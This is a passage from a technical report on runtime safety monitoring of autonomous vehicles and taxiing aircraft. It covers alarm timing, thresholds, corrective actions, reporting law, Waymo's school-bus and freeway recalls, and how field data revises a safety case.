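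| Counting back from the runway edge | Seconds of travel at full speed |
|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | 2.14 |
| Waiting for the brakes to take hold | 0.30 |
| Calculating the probability | 0.10 |
| Waiting for the next decision | Up to 0.33 |
| **Total needed** | **2.87** |
| Available after the aircraft passes 2 m | 2.00 |
| **Warning needed before it passes 2 m** | **0.87** |

A trigger that fires only after the aircraft has passed 2 m is too late for a full stop. The forecast can provide the missing 0.87 seconds, but only if it is accurate three steps ahead. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) measures timeliness as the number of time steps between the alarm and the violation.

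The interval between checks can delay a trigger more than the calculation does. For driving, *ProbGuard* suggests running its monitor only every 0.5 to 1 second to save computing time, although each run takes about 0.1 seconds. A danger that arises just after a check could go unnoticed for almost a second.

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a deadline changes the assessment of a monitor. The researchers simulated a small self-driving car among six crossing vehicles and calculated the last moment at which braking could still prevent each collision. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before that moment. Of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. A set of 15 detectors based on distance and speed gave a timely warning in 47% of these 309 scenarios. A new signal, which measures how hard the car's controller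 has to work to avoid other vehicles, did so in 69%. The researchers had tuned both to a false-alarm rate of at most 10% in harmless scenarios.

Neither method gave a timely warning in 78 of the collisions, although each had at least one alarm. The best alarm typically came 0.05 seconds too late. A test that ignored timing would have counted all 78 as successes. When the team reran the 85 scenarios in which only the new signal had given a timely warning, with full braking from the alarm onwards, the car avoided the collision in 82. In a separate test, delaying every measurement by 0.1 seconds raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969.

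The time budget must be much larger if a person has to respond. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied how drivers took over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

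Many of these drivers had already noticed a problem, since about two-thirds of those who braked or steered began before the system disengaged. A driver reacting to an unexpected alarm will probably need longer. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-critical situations.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. For the aircraft, waiting for three alarms delays the response by two intervals, or 0.66 seconds. It then needs 1.53 seconds of warning before the 2 m limit, up from 0.87, so the forecast must be accurate five steps ahead instead of three.

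The benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. The table uses the same monitor as before and assumes that the aircraft stays on one side of the limit for all three decisions. In the last column, a false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and a correct alarm a 95% chance:

| | One alarm | Three in a row, independent errors | Three in a row, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
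| False alarms | 2% | 0.0008% | 1.3% |
| Violations caught | 80% | 51% | 72% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4% | 98% | 5% |

With independent errors, almost every alarm is real, but the monitor misses nearly half of the violations. With correlated errors, the extra wait makes very little difference. The last column is closer to how a camera monitor would probably perform, because the same glare or fog affects several images in a row. The aircraft's monitor also carries its earlier probabilities forward, so successive outputs share much of the same evidence.

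Acting on any two alarms out of three is often a better compromise. If errors are independent, it catches 90% of violations and reduces false alarms to 0.12%. It can also respond one interval sooner. Correlated errors weaken this rule too, so designers should measure the effect on recorded runs instead of multiplying the rates.

Averaging the score over time causes a similar delay. Hartsell and colleagues smooth their estimated collision rate over the latest 20 values, a number they chose to balance smoothness against delay. If each cycle takes the 0.218 seconds they measured, the average covers more than four seconds. A sudden rise from zero to twice the threshold would take about 2.2 seconds to set off the trigger, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 33 m. A designer can reduce this delay by smoothing moderate values but acting immediately on very high ones.

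### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a degraded mode

If the aircraft slows down at 30% and speeds up again as soon as the probability falls below 30%, readings of 29%, 31%, 28% and 32% will make it switch back and forth. Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means using a lower threshold for leaving the slower mode than for entering it. For example, the aircraft could slow down at 30% and resume normal speed only below 15%. They can also require the probability to stay below 15% for a few seconds before the aircraft speeds up, since speeding up late is usually much less dangerous than slowing down late.

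The cost rule can set the lower threshold. Suppose each return to normal speed adds half the cost of a needless stop, because of wear and the chance of having to slow down again. Resuming is then worthwhile only below (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 2.3), or 15%.

Without such a cost, a planner can switch back and forth between modes. In *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023), a simulated cargo ship's planner used a more reliable but less economical engine mode near an island, returned to the economical mode for one stretch of the route, and then went back to the more reliable one. The researchers note that such switching is generally unwanted and that they left out the costs and delays of starting an engine.

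Leaving a degraded mode can also require new evidence. If the aircraft stops because fog hides the markings, its camera keeps recording the same fog. The probability may then stay above 15% until the fog clears or someone checks the aircraft's position by other means.

### Setting the threshold from an error rate

Designers who cannot agree on how serious each kind of error is can choose an acceptable error rate instead. Calibrating the trigger on successful runs with conformal prediction limits false alarms, as in the robot monitors described earlier and in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses unsafe runs instead, which limits the share of violations that the monitor misses.

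Feldman and colleagues simulated a test pilot moving the rudder sharply one way and then the other in an aircraft whose exact handling was unknown. A run was unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the alert had to come 0.25 seconds earlier. The monitor's miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But the team set each threshold from only 50 unsafe runs, too few for the method to guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would require 999 unsafe runs. A warning of 0.25 seconds also gives a pilot very little time to react.

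The team compared their general monitor with simpler ones at the same permitted miss rates. A threshold on predicted sideways acceleration gave the fewest false alerts, fewer than the general monitor. A threshold on present acceleration did worse, so the forecast was useful even though the safety limit was simple. The general monitor is meant for limits that are harder to check in flight.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two ways to set a threshold on the same score. One balances false alarms and misses on recorded data, and the other limits the share of real events that the monitor misses. The paper proposes the second for safety-critical monitoring, where a miss is often worse than a false alarm. Choosing this limit still implies a judgment about how to weigh misses against false alarms. A designer who limits misses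 to 5% and accepts whatever false alarms result has not checked whether 4% or 10% would be better.

### Trying several thresholds in simulation

Designers can also run the whole vehicle with different thresholds and count what happens. *AutoAgent0* (2026) did this for a self-driving system in which a checker scores each planned path and rejects those that score too low. The test had 34 simulated routes, and these are the results for five of the six thresholds:

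| Minimum score | Collisions | Routes not finished in time | Planned paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 4.2% |

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.43, which gave the best driving score and the highest share of successful routes. Raising it to 0.60 prevented one collision but left six more routes unfinished. By the cost rule, 0.60 is better if one collision is worse than six unfinished routes, which is surely true if the collision injures someone.

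The collision counts are too small to show which threshold is best. Collisions rose from two to five when the threshold went from 0.43 to 0.45. A stricter checker should not normally cause more collisions, so chance probably explains much of the difference. The researchers do not claim that 0.43 is the best value in other scenarios. A designer who selects a threshold this way should test it again on new routes, because the best of six results is likely to be partly luck.

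### An acceptable rate for each class of severity

A risk monitor often outputs a rate of harm, which designers can compare with the highest rate they would accept. Hartsell and colleagues assign every event in the bow-tie diagram to a severity class and give each class a maximum acceptable rate. In their example, approaching an obstruction too fast is minor and a collision is catastrophic. When the estimated risk of a hazard exceeds its limit, the corresponding goal in the safety case no longer holds and the vehicle carries out a contingency plan, in which the car stops or the underwater vehicle surfaces.

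This method links the trigger directly to the target level of safety, but the target is an average over a long period and the monitor estimates the rate at one moment. Suppose the target is one serious collision in 10 million hours. A car that spent 1% of its time at busy junctions with 20 times the target rate, and the rest at half the target rate, would average only 70% of the target. If the trigger used the target as its limit, the car would still stop at every busy junction. The designer therefore needs a higher limit for single moments and a separate check on the total risk over a trip or a month.

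Their simulation cannot show whether such limits work, because the car crashed so often that it would have exceeded any realistic limit almost all the time. An acceptable rate also isn't enough to determine whether the contingency plan is safer than continuing. For example, stopping in a fast lane could be more dangerous than driving slowly to an exit.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

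The cost rule extends to more than two actions. The designer estimates what each action would cost if the property holds and if it does not, and the vehicle chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. For the aircraft, with invented costs in needless stops, the choice could be:

| Action | Cost if the offset is below 2 m | Cost if it is 2 m or more | Cheapest when the probability of a violation is |
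|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10 | Below 3% |
| Slow down | 0.2 | 4 | 3 to 21% |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | Above 21% |

If the aircraft could only continue or stop, it would stop at 10%. If it can also take a milder action, it responds much earlier but stops less often. Using a single threshold for every response therefore wastes some of the information in the monitor's output.

Work on autonomous ships uses this approach. In *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022), a controller weighs risk against operating costs to choose the ship's machinery, control mode and speed. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for designing and verifying such controllers.

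The planner for the simulated crewless cargo ship predicts how long the wind and current would take to push the ship aground if the engine failed, then estimates the chance that the ship could restart an engine in time. It multiplies the probability of grounding by the cost, which can include damage to the ship, cargo, shore and environment, and adds the cost of fuel.

Suppose a grounding costs 10 million euros, and its probability over the next stretch is 1 in 100,000 in the economical mode and 1 in a million in the reliable mode. The reliable mode then cuts the expected loss from 100 euros to 10, which justifies spending an extra 50 euros on fuel. In open water, where both probabilities are ten times lower, it saves only 9 euros and doesn't justify the fuel. The planner can therefore switch modes according to the situation, without anyone setting a fixed risk threshold. In the simulation,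 it also chose the slower of two routes because the total expected cost was lower. The researchers describe their cost weights as ad hoc, so the result shows how the method behaves, but not that its choices are right for a real ship.

The main difficulty is valuing fuel, delays and injuries in the same unit. The choice of risk measure can also change the result, as it did in the vessel tests by Kristensen and colleagues. The expected cost can stay low despite a brief but serious danger if the rest of the route adds little to it.

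For this reason, some designers add a fixed limit. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* describes an underwater vehicle that maximizes the value of a mission under ice while keeping its predicted risk below a cap. Gezer and colleagues let the designer set their route planner's risk limit, which could be derived from the acceptable rate for the most severe class of harm. The cost calculation would then be used to choose only among actions the safety case already permits.

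## Choosing the corrective action for each trigger

A safety case should state in advance what each trigger sets off and who may order it, because there may be no time to settle either question once the trigger has fired. These are the main actions, roughly from fastest to slowest:

| Action | Takes effect in | Monitor that can justify it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | About a second | Confidence or risk monitor | The vehicle |
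| Stop, or reach another safe state | Seconds | Confidence or risk monitor at a higher threshold, or a yes-or-no fault monitor | The vehicle |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Seconds or less | Confidence monitor on the learned component | The vehicle |
| Call a remote human | Seconds to minutes | Confidence monitor, if the vehicle can wait safely | The vehicle asks and a person answers |
| Bar a road type or weather condition | Hours | SPI for that condition, or one serious event | The operator's safety staff |
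| Pause the fleet | Hours | SPI, or an event whose cause every vehicle shares | The operator, or a regulator that can suspend its permit |
| Change the software | Weeks | SPI, together with a known cause | The operator's engineers and safety staff |
| Withdraw the safety claim | Weeks or more | SPI violation that an investigation has confirmed | Whoever is responsible for the safety case, and the regulator if the approval relied on the claim |

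The fast actions are easy to reverse, so weak evidence can justify them. A 30% probability of being off the line is a good reason to slow an aircraft down but not to rewrite its software. A software change needs evidence about the cause. Collecting that evidence takes time, and the operator often has to restrict the service in the meantime.

### Commands during a taxi operation

In the taxiing aircraft, a *contingency management system* issues the commands to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues left a principled method for choosing among these commands to future work. They also designed a display that shows the monitor's output to a safety crew observing the aircraft.

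Slowing the aircraft early, when the probability of a violation is still low, reduces the harm from an excursion and can also make a later command to stop effective. At 25 knots, a trigger that fires at the 2 m limit is too late, because the aircraft needs 37 m to stop and has only about 26 m before it leaves the runway. At 10 knots, if it drifts off at the same angle, it still has about 26 m but needs only about 8 m to stop.

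Stopping has its own hazard, because the aircraft may be on a runway where another is about to land. The stop command should therefore also alert air traffic control. Switching to a simpler controller avoids blocking the runway, but only if that controller can steer without the unreliable sensor. A conventional controller that still gets its position from the fogged camera will follow the same wrong estimate.

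### When the action adds risk

The choice of safe state has to depend on where the vehicle is and what still works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car on a freeway loses one of its cameras. If it drives slowly to the next exit, the chance of a crash is 1 in 20,000. If it stops in its lane and waits 20 minutes for help, the chance that another vehicle hits it is 1 in 2,000. Stopping is ten times as dangerous, even though the trigger fired correctly. If the car had lost all its cameras, driving on would probably be more dangerous than stopping.

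A stationary car can also get in the way of an ambulance. In July 2026 the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

Pulling over after a collision can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

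Calling a human can also add risk. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit, and the investigation is still open.

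The car was already in a safe state when it asked, and it left that state because of the answer. A safer design would treat the answer as evidence instead of permission. Suppose the car estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and assistants give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32%. If driving past a loading bus is at least three times as bad as a needless wait, the car should stay where it is and ask again. Designers could also let the car become more cautious after one person's answer but require a second confirmation before it becomes less cautious.

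### Restricting where and when the fleet drives

Waymo's recall reports show how an operator chooses between the slower actions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, while engineers were still developing a permanent remedy.

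One event was enough to justify corrective action in this case. It gave almost no information about how often the cars would drive into floods, but it proved that they could, and deep water can make a car uncontrollable. A statistical trigger would have required more cars to drive into floods first.

The freeway recall shows how a restriction can end too early. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing six events in Phoenix in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed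 the root causes. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The first restriction could be lifted once certain measures were in place, but those measures did not prevent the events near San Francisco. A better condition is evidence that the claim holds again, such as cars with a human supervisor on board correctly handling a set number of construction zones.

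According to these reports, the Field Safety Committee could restrict driving at once, and the Safety Board decided on recalls. This division suits the tasks because a restriction has to come quickly, whereas a recall is a formal finding about a defect.

### What the law requires

Legal duties provide a separate set of triggers, most of which respond to single events:

| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Status |
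|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | A crash with automated driving in use during the last 30 seconds that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, deploys an airbag or requires a tow | Report within five days | Current version took effect on 16 June 2025 |
| The same order | A less serious crash with over $1,000 of property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | As above |
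| US recall rules | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | Notify NHTSA within five working days | In force |
| California testing rules | A collision that causes damage, injury or death | Report within ten days | As the rules stood in 2025 |
| California Assembly Bill 1777 | An emergency official tells the company to keep its cars out of an area | Direct the fleet away within two minutes | Applies from 1 July 2026 |
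| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The driver ignores a request to take over | Begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request | In force since 2021 |
| UN rules for fully driverless vehicles | Safety-relevant events in service | Monitor and report them | Adopted in June 2026, not yet binding |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | Safety-relevant events in service | Report to the approval authority | In force since 2022 |
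| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised vehicle no longer meets the requirements | The government may suspend or withdraw authorisation | Passed in May 2024; in 2025 the government aimed for full operation in the second half of 2027 |

The US order worked as intended after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

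A recall also requires the manufacturer to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) after the freeway recall. A company that does not answer NHTSA's questions during an investigation risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

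None of the triggers in the table is a rate, such as violations per million miles, so an operator that meets every reporting deadline may still have no trigger for a slow deterioration. The US order also covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. California partly closed that gap in July 2026, when its police gained the power to issue notices to manufacturers for traffic violations by driverless cars. NHTSA plans a rule that would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to the Office of Management and Budget, but the first step is only to ask for public comment.

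### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause of the fault in the best-documented road case, which led to no reported collision. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

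| Date | What happened | Count known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring records the first event it later links to the fault | 1 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta | 1 in NHTSA's file |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software fix | Not published |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet | Not published |
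| 20 November | Austin's school district demands a halt during school travel hours | 19 in Austin |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 12 citations linked to the fault |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district reports further events | 24 in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked | Total confidential |

When NHTSA opened its investigation, it knew of one incident but judged the likelihood of earlier similar ones to be high, and it noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Austin school district already had such incidents on video, but its bus drivers hadn't reported them. Staff found them only when the Atlanta case prompted them to review the footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least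 20 times*.

On 5 November Waymo assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that five of the 19 events had happened since then. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have had the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. The director of NHTSA's defects office then asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether Waymo had stopped driving during those hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

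Waymo announced the recall but declined to suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The comparison is plausible, since five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. But the claim that a car stays stopped while the stop arm is out is a separate one, and every illegal pass by a Waymo car counts against it, whatever other drivers do.

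The absence of collisions is also weaker support than it seems. Waymo linked 12 citations and one earlier event to the fault. With 95% confidence, these 13 passes without a collision rule out only a collision chance above about 21% per pass. A 1% chance would fit the same record and would still be alarming where children are crossing.

### When an indicator would have fired

Waymo has not published an SPI for school buses, so any answer has to assume one. Suppose the safety case allowed one illegal pass per 10 million miles, which the fleet drove in five weeks. A trigger that fires on the fourth illegal pass within that distance would give a false alarm about 2% of the time.

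Waymo's first linked event was on 22 September, and the 12 citations ran from 25 September to 14 November. If the citations were evenly spaced, the fourth event came around 4 October, 26 days before Waymo ordered the fix and more than six weeks before the whole fleet had it. A trigger on any single event would have fired on 22 September. These dates assume that the operator detects each event when it happens. An indicator based on citations would have fired later, because the district had to find the events on video first.

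Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, since a car that never encounters a stopped school bus can't pass one illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would make it possible to calculate the rate of illegal passes per encounter. The figure is not public.

Either trigger would have justified an immediate investigation. By 20 November, with 19 events and at least five since the company's assurance, the case for pausing service during school travel hours was strong. The demanded pause would have suspended service for about eight hours each school day. By comparison, Waymo restricted its service after one flooded road and after six freeway events the following spring.

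### Whether the fix worked

Violations continued after the fix. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, School Transportation News, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December and that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Education Week (2026) gives 23 for the same month.

The higher figure means five more events after the district's November letter, which put the earlier average at 1.5 a week. If schools were open for six of the following weeks, nine events would be expected at that rate, and five or fewer would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The fix may have helped, but these counts are too small to show it.

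Some of the events probably had other causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault when the district had already counted 19 events, and the district's count began in the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the faulty release. The car on 12 January stopped and moved on only after the remote assistant's mistake. An operator in this position needs one indicator for the repaired fault and another for all illegal passes, because the first could fall to zero while children remained at risk.

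NHTSA's inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin figures up to January cannot explain why most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix, because at least 19 of the 24 events were known by 20 November. NHTSA must therefore have counted later events, events elsewhere or events that the district missed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation, and the Austin bus drivers had reported none of the early violations.

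## Revising risk estimates and the safety case from field data

After a trigger fires and the operator deals with the immediate danger, the safety case still contains the old risk estimates. Someone has to decide how far the new data should change them and whether the system still meets its target. Denney and Pai work through this revision for perception failover, the barrier that switches off the taxiing aircraft's learned perception.

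### Updating a barrier and the risk of an excursion

The barrier succeeded in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated success rate before service was 75%, the mean of Beta(24, 8). The operator then let the learned perception stay in use for longer, to clear the runway faster, and the barrier failed in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations at dusk on a wet runway. Adding these 6 successes and 4 failures gave Beta(30, 12), which lowered the mean to 71.4%.

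Denney and Pai also revise the probability of the threat, which is that the markings disappear. They had assumed that this happens in 5% of operations on average, with a prior of Beta(10, 190). The barrier can fail only when the markings have disappeared, so they count four disappearances in ten operations, which gives Beta(14, 196) and a mean of 6.7%. Both revisions together raise the estimated chance of a runway excursion from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The *risk ratio*, the current estimate divided by the approved baseline, is 1.49.

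Most of this increase comes from the threat. The two updates also treat the other six operations inconsistently. They count as successes for the barrier, which requires the markings to have disappeared, but as operations with visible markings for the threat. The table shows what happens under other ways of counting:

| How the ten operations count | Barrier fails | Markings disappear | Risk ratio |
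|---|---|---|---|
| Only the barrier's estimate changes | 28.6% | 5.0% | 1.13 |
| As published | 28.6% | 6.7% | 1.49 |
| Markings disappeared in four operations, and the barrier failed each time | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.73 |
| Markings disappeared in all ten | 28.6% | 9.5% | 2.10 |

Only the second row is published. The other rows are based on the assumption that the model multiplies probabilities along each path of the bow-tie diagram. Under that assumption, hidden markings account for about 94% of the baseline risk. Both consistent ways of counting give a higher ratio than the published one, which is another reason to count demands separately.

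The calculation also assumes that the 32 flight tests still describe the barrier, although the operator has changed how the barrier works. The ten recent operations alone suggest a success rate of about 60%, with a 95% range from roughly 31 to 83%. Including the old tests makes the estimate steadier but hides part of the effect of the change. Denney and Pai's software passes only the mean of each estimate through the diagram, so the final figure has no range, though they plan to add one.

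### Which signal should govern

The evidence from these ten operations is mixed. The barrier failed 4 times, which violates its own indicator's limit of 2 failures in 10, derived from the flight tests. The risk ratio has also risen by half. But the excursion stays in the same category of the risk matrix, a grid of five levels of likelihood and five of severity, and its risk is still "low". Denney and Pai write that the unchanged category suggests the relaxed barrier may be acceptably safe, but that the ratio shows a growing risk.

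The category is the weakest of these signals because, if one level of likelihood covers a factor of ten, the risk can grow almost tenfold without leaving that level. The numerical target is stricter here. The indicator for this context allows one excursion in 100,000 operations, and the baseline of 1.6 in 100,000 was already above that. The example meets its target only under the paper's assumption that the "low" category meets it.

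The indicator reacts first but often gives false alarms. If the barrier still fails a quarter of the time, there is a 22% chance of four or more failures in ten uses.

A violated indicator should trigger an investigation, and an unchanged category should not be enough reason to close it. The risk ratio can determine how urgent the investigation is. The operator in this example also knows what changed just before the failures, so it should restore the old setting while it collects more data. Until it has that data, the safety case has no support for its claim that the barrier works as well as it did in the tests.

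### Practical drift

In the next step of the example, the operator lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai suppose that braking now succeeds about 96% of the time. The estimated chance of an excursion rises to 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times the baseline and exceeds the target, although no aircraft has left the runway.

If the model multiplies failure probabilities, the tenfold jump in risk implies that braking's success rate fell from about 99.6% to 96%, so its failure rate rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 25. Perception failover's success rate fell by almost the same number of percentage points, from 75% to 71.4%, but that alone raised the risk by only 13%. Operators should therefore compare failure rates, because a small loss in a very reliable barrier can raise risk far more than the same loss in a weak one.

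No one would have recognized the risk from the accident record, because at 2.4 excursions per 10,000 operations, the chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without an excursion is still 79%. Practical drift continues because the operator sees shorter runway times and no harm, and so has reason to relax something else.

Baron, an aviation consultant, describes an airline whose staff routinely skipped the procedures for handing over work between shifts. After an accident, the airline immediately went back to following them. Baron warns that organisations tend to drift again even after a serious event, so a single correction is not enough.

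Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from drift in the operating environment. A falling estimate for a barrier suggests practical drift, and a rising estimate for a threat suggests environmental drift. By that test, more frequent loss of the markings, an environmental change, accounts for about two-thirds of the published increase in the first step, measured on a logarithmic scale. An operator who looked only at the ratio of 1.49 might tighten the barrier even though worn paint was the larger problem.

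One proposal is to fit a line to successive risk ratios, so that its slope shows the direction and speed of the drift in risk. Unlike an absolute estimate, the ratio does not require knowing exactly how reliable emergency braking is, for example, provided that reliability has not changed, because the unknown value cancels out. As with alert levels, the comparison must always use the original baseline, because accepting each year's estimate as the new baseline would hide the drift.

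The same caution applies to editing the safety case. An engineer could remove the violation by changing the barrier's claimed success rate from 75% to 71%. That is legitimate only if the engineer also shows in the argument that the whole system meets its target with the weaker barrier, and if someone with authority to approve the system accepts the change.

### Penalising a claim for each violation

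A Bayesian update gives every trial the same weight, so a long test record can drown out a sudden failure. Herd and Heinemann designed an update that reacts faster. It uses *subjective logic*, in which an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. *Belief* is the share of support for the claim, *disbelief* is the share against it, and *uncertainty* is the share that remains open for lack of evidence. After *r* good and *s* bad results:

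belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Their example is a claim about the performance of a traffic-cone detector, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. Belief in the claim starts at 95.6%. (The team then add some uncertainty because the test data may have flaws, which the calculations here leave out.)

During operation, a monitor examines camera frames in windows of ten. A frame is bad if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After each window, the software does two things:

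1. It adds the good and bad frames to the earlier evidence. This step alone is an ordinary Bayesian update.
2. It moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations in that window.

The operation in step 2 comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues, who developed it to show how a defeater weakens a numerical safety argument.

Suppose a window has 8 good frames and 2 bad ones. Its disbelief is 2/12, or one sixth. If the software moves that share of the belief, the result is:

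| | Before | Step 1 only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 95.6% | 95.5% | 79.6% |
| Disbelief | 4.3% | 4.4% | 20.3% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The plain update barely changes the estimate, because it adds only ten frames to 2,440 earlier trials. The penalty lowers the estimate by 16 percentage points in one step, which has the same effect as reclassifying 390 of the earlier successes as failures.

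Confidence in the detector recovers slowly by design after a bad window, but more earlier testing makes the recovery even slower, which is awkward. Each window without violations adds less than 0.1 points, so it takes nearly 900 of them to return confidence to its starting value. If the earlier tests counted for only 100 trials with the same success rate, the bad window would lower confidence by about as much, but 30 clean windows would be enough to restore it.

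The result is no longer a probability. After ten windows with 2 bad frames each, belief falls to 16%, although 80% of the frames were good. Analysts can't put this number into the bow-tie diagram or use it to compare the expected costs of stopping and continuing. Herd and Heinemann accept this. They call the method "explicitly non-Bayesian" and prioritize a quick response to danger over an exact probability.

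Their reason is good, because the plain update assumes that the detector's error rate never changes. If mud has just covered the lens, the 2,440 tests don't show how well the detector works now. But other methods can react quickly and still give a probability. An engineer could give old results less weight, or calculate the probability that the detector meets its requirement. If the requirement is that 90% of frames are good, and 80 out of 100 frames were good, that probability is below 1%, assuming independent frames and no earlier evidence.

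Successive frames are probably not independent, which affects both methods. Both updates in the example also add counts of frames to counts of cones as if they were the same kind of trial, although a frame can count as good even when the detector misses four cones out of ten. The simulator supplied the true positions of the cones, which a car in service would not have.

The penalised score therefore works best as an alarm, with a threshold chosen by replaying recorded drives, while the risk calculation uses an ordinary Bayesian estimate. Herd and Heinemann regard their method and Denney and Pai's as complementary. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set time or number of observations, to prevent overreaction, and recording every decision for auditors.

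### What a fleet-wide average can hide

Both methods can mislead if they pool data from easy and difficult conditions. *CUBICS* measured this with an object detector tested on 10,000 driving images. For pedestrians, the results included:

| Conditions | Pedestrians in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
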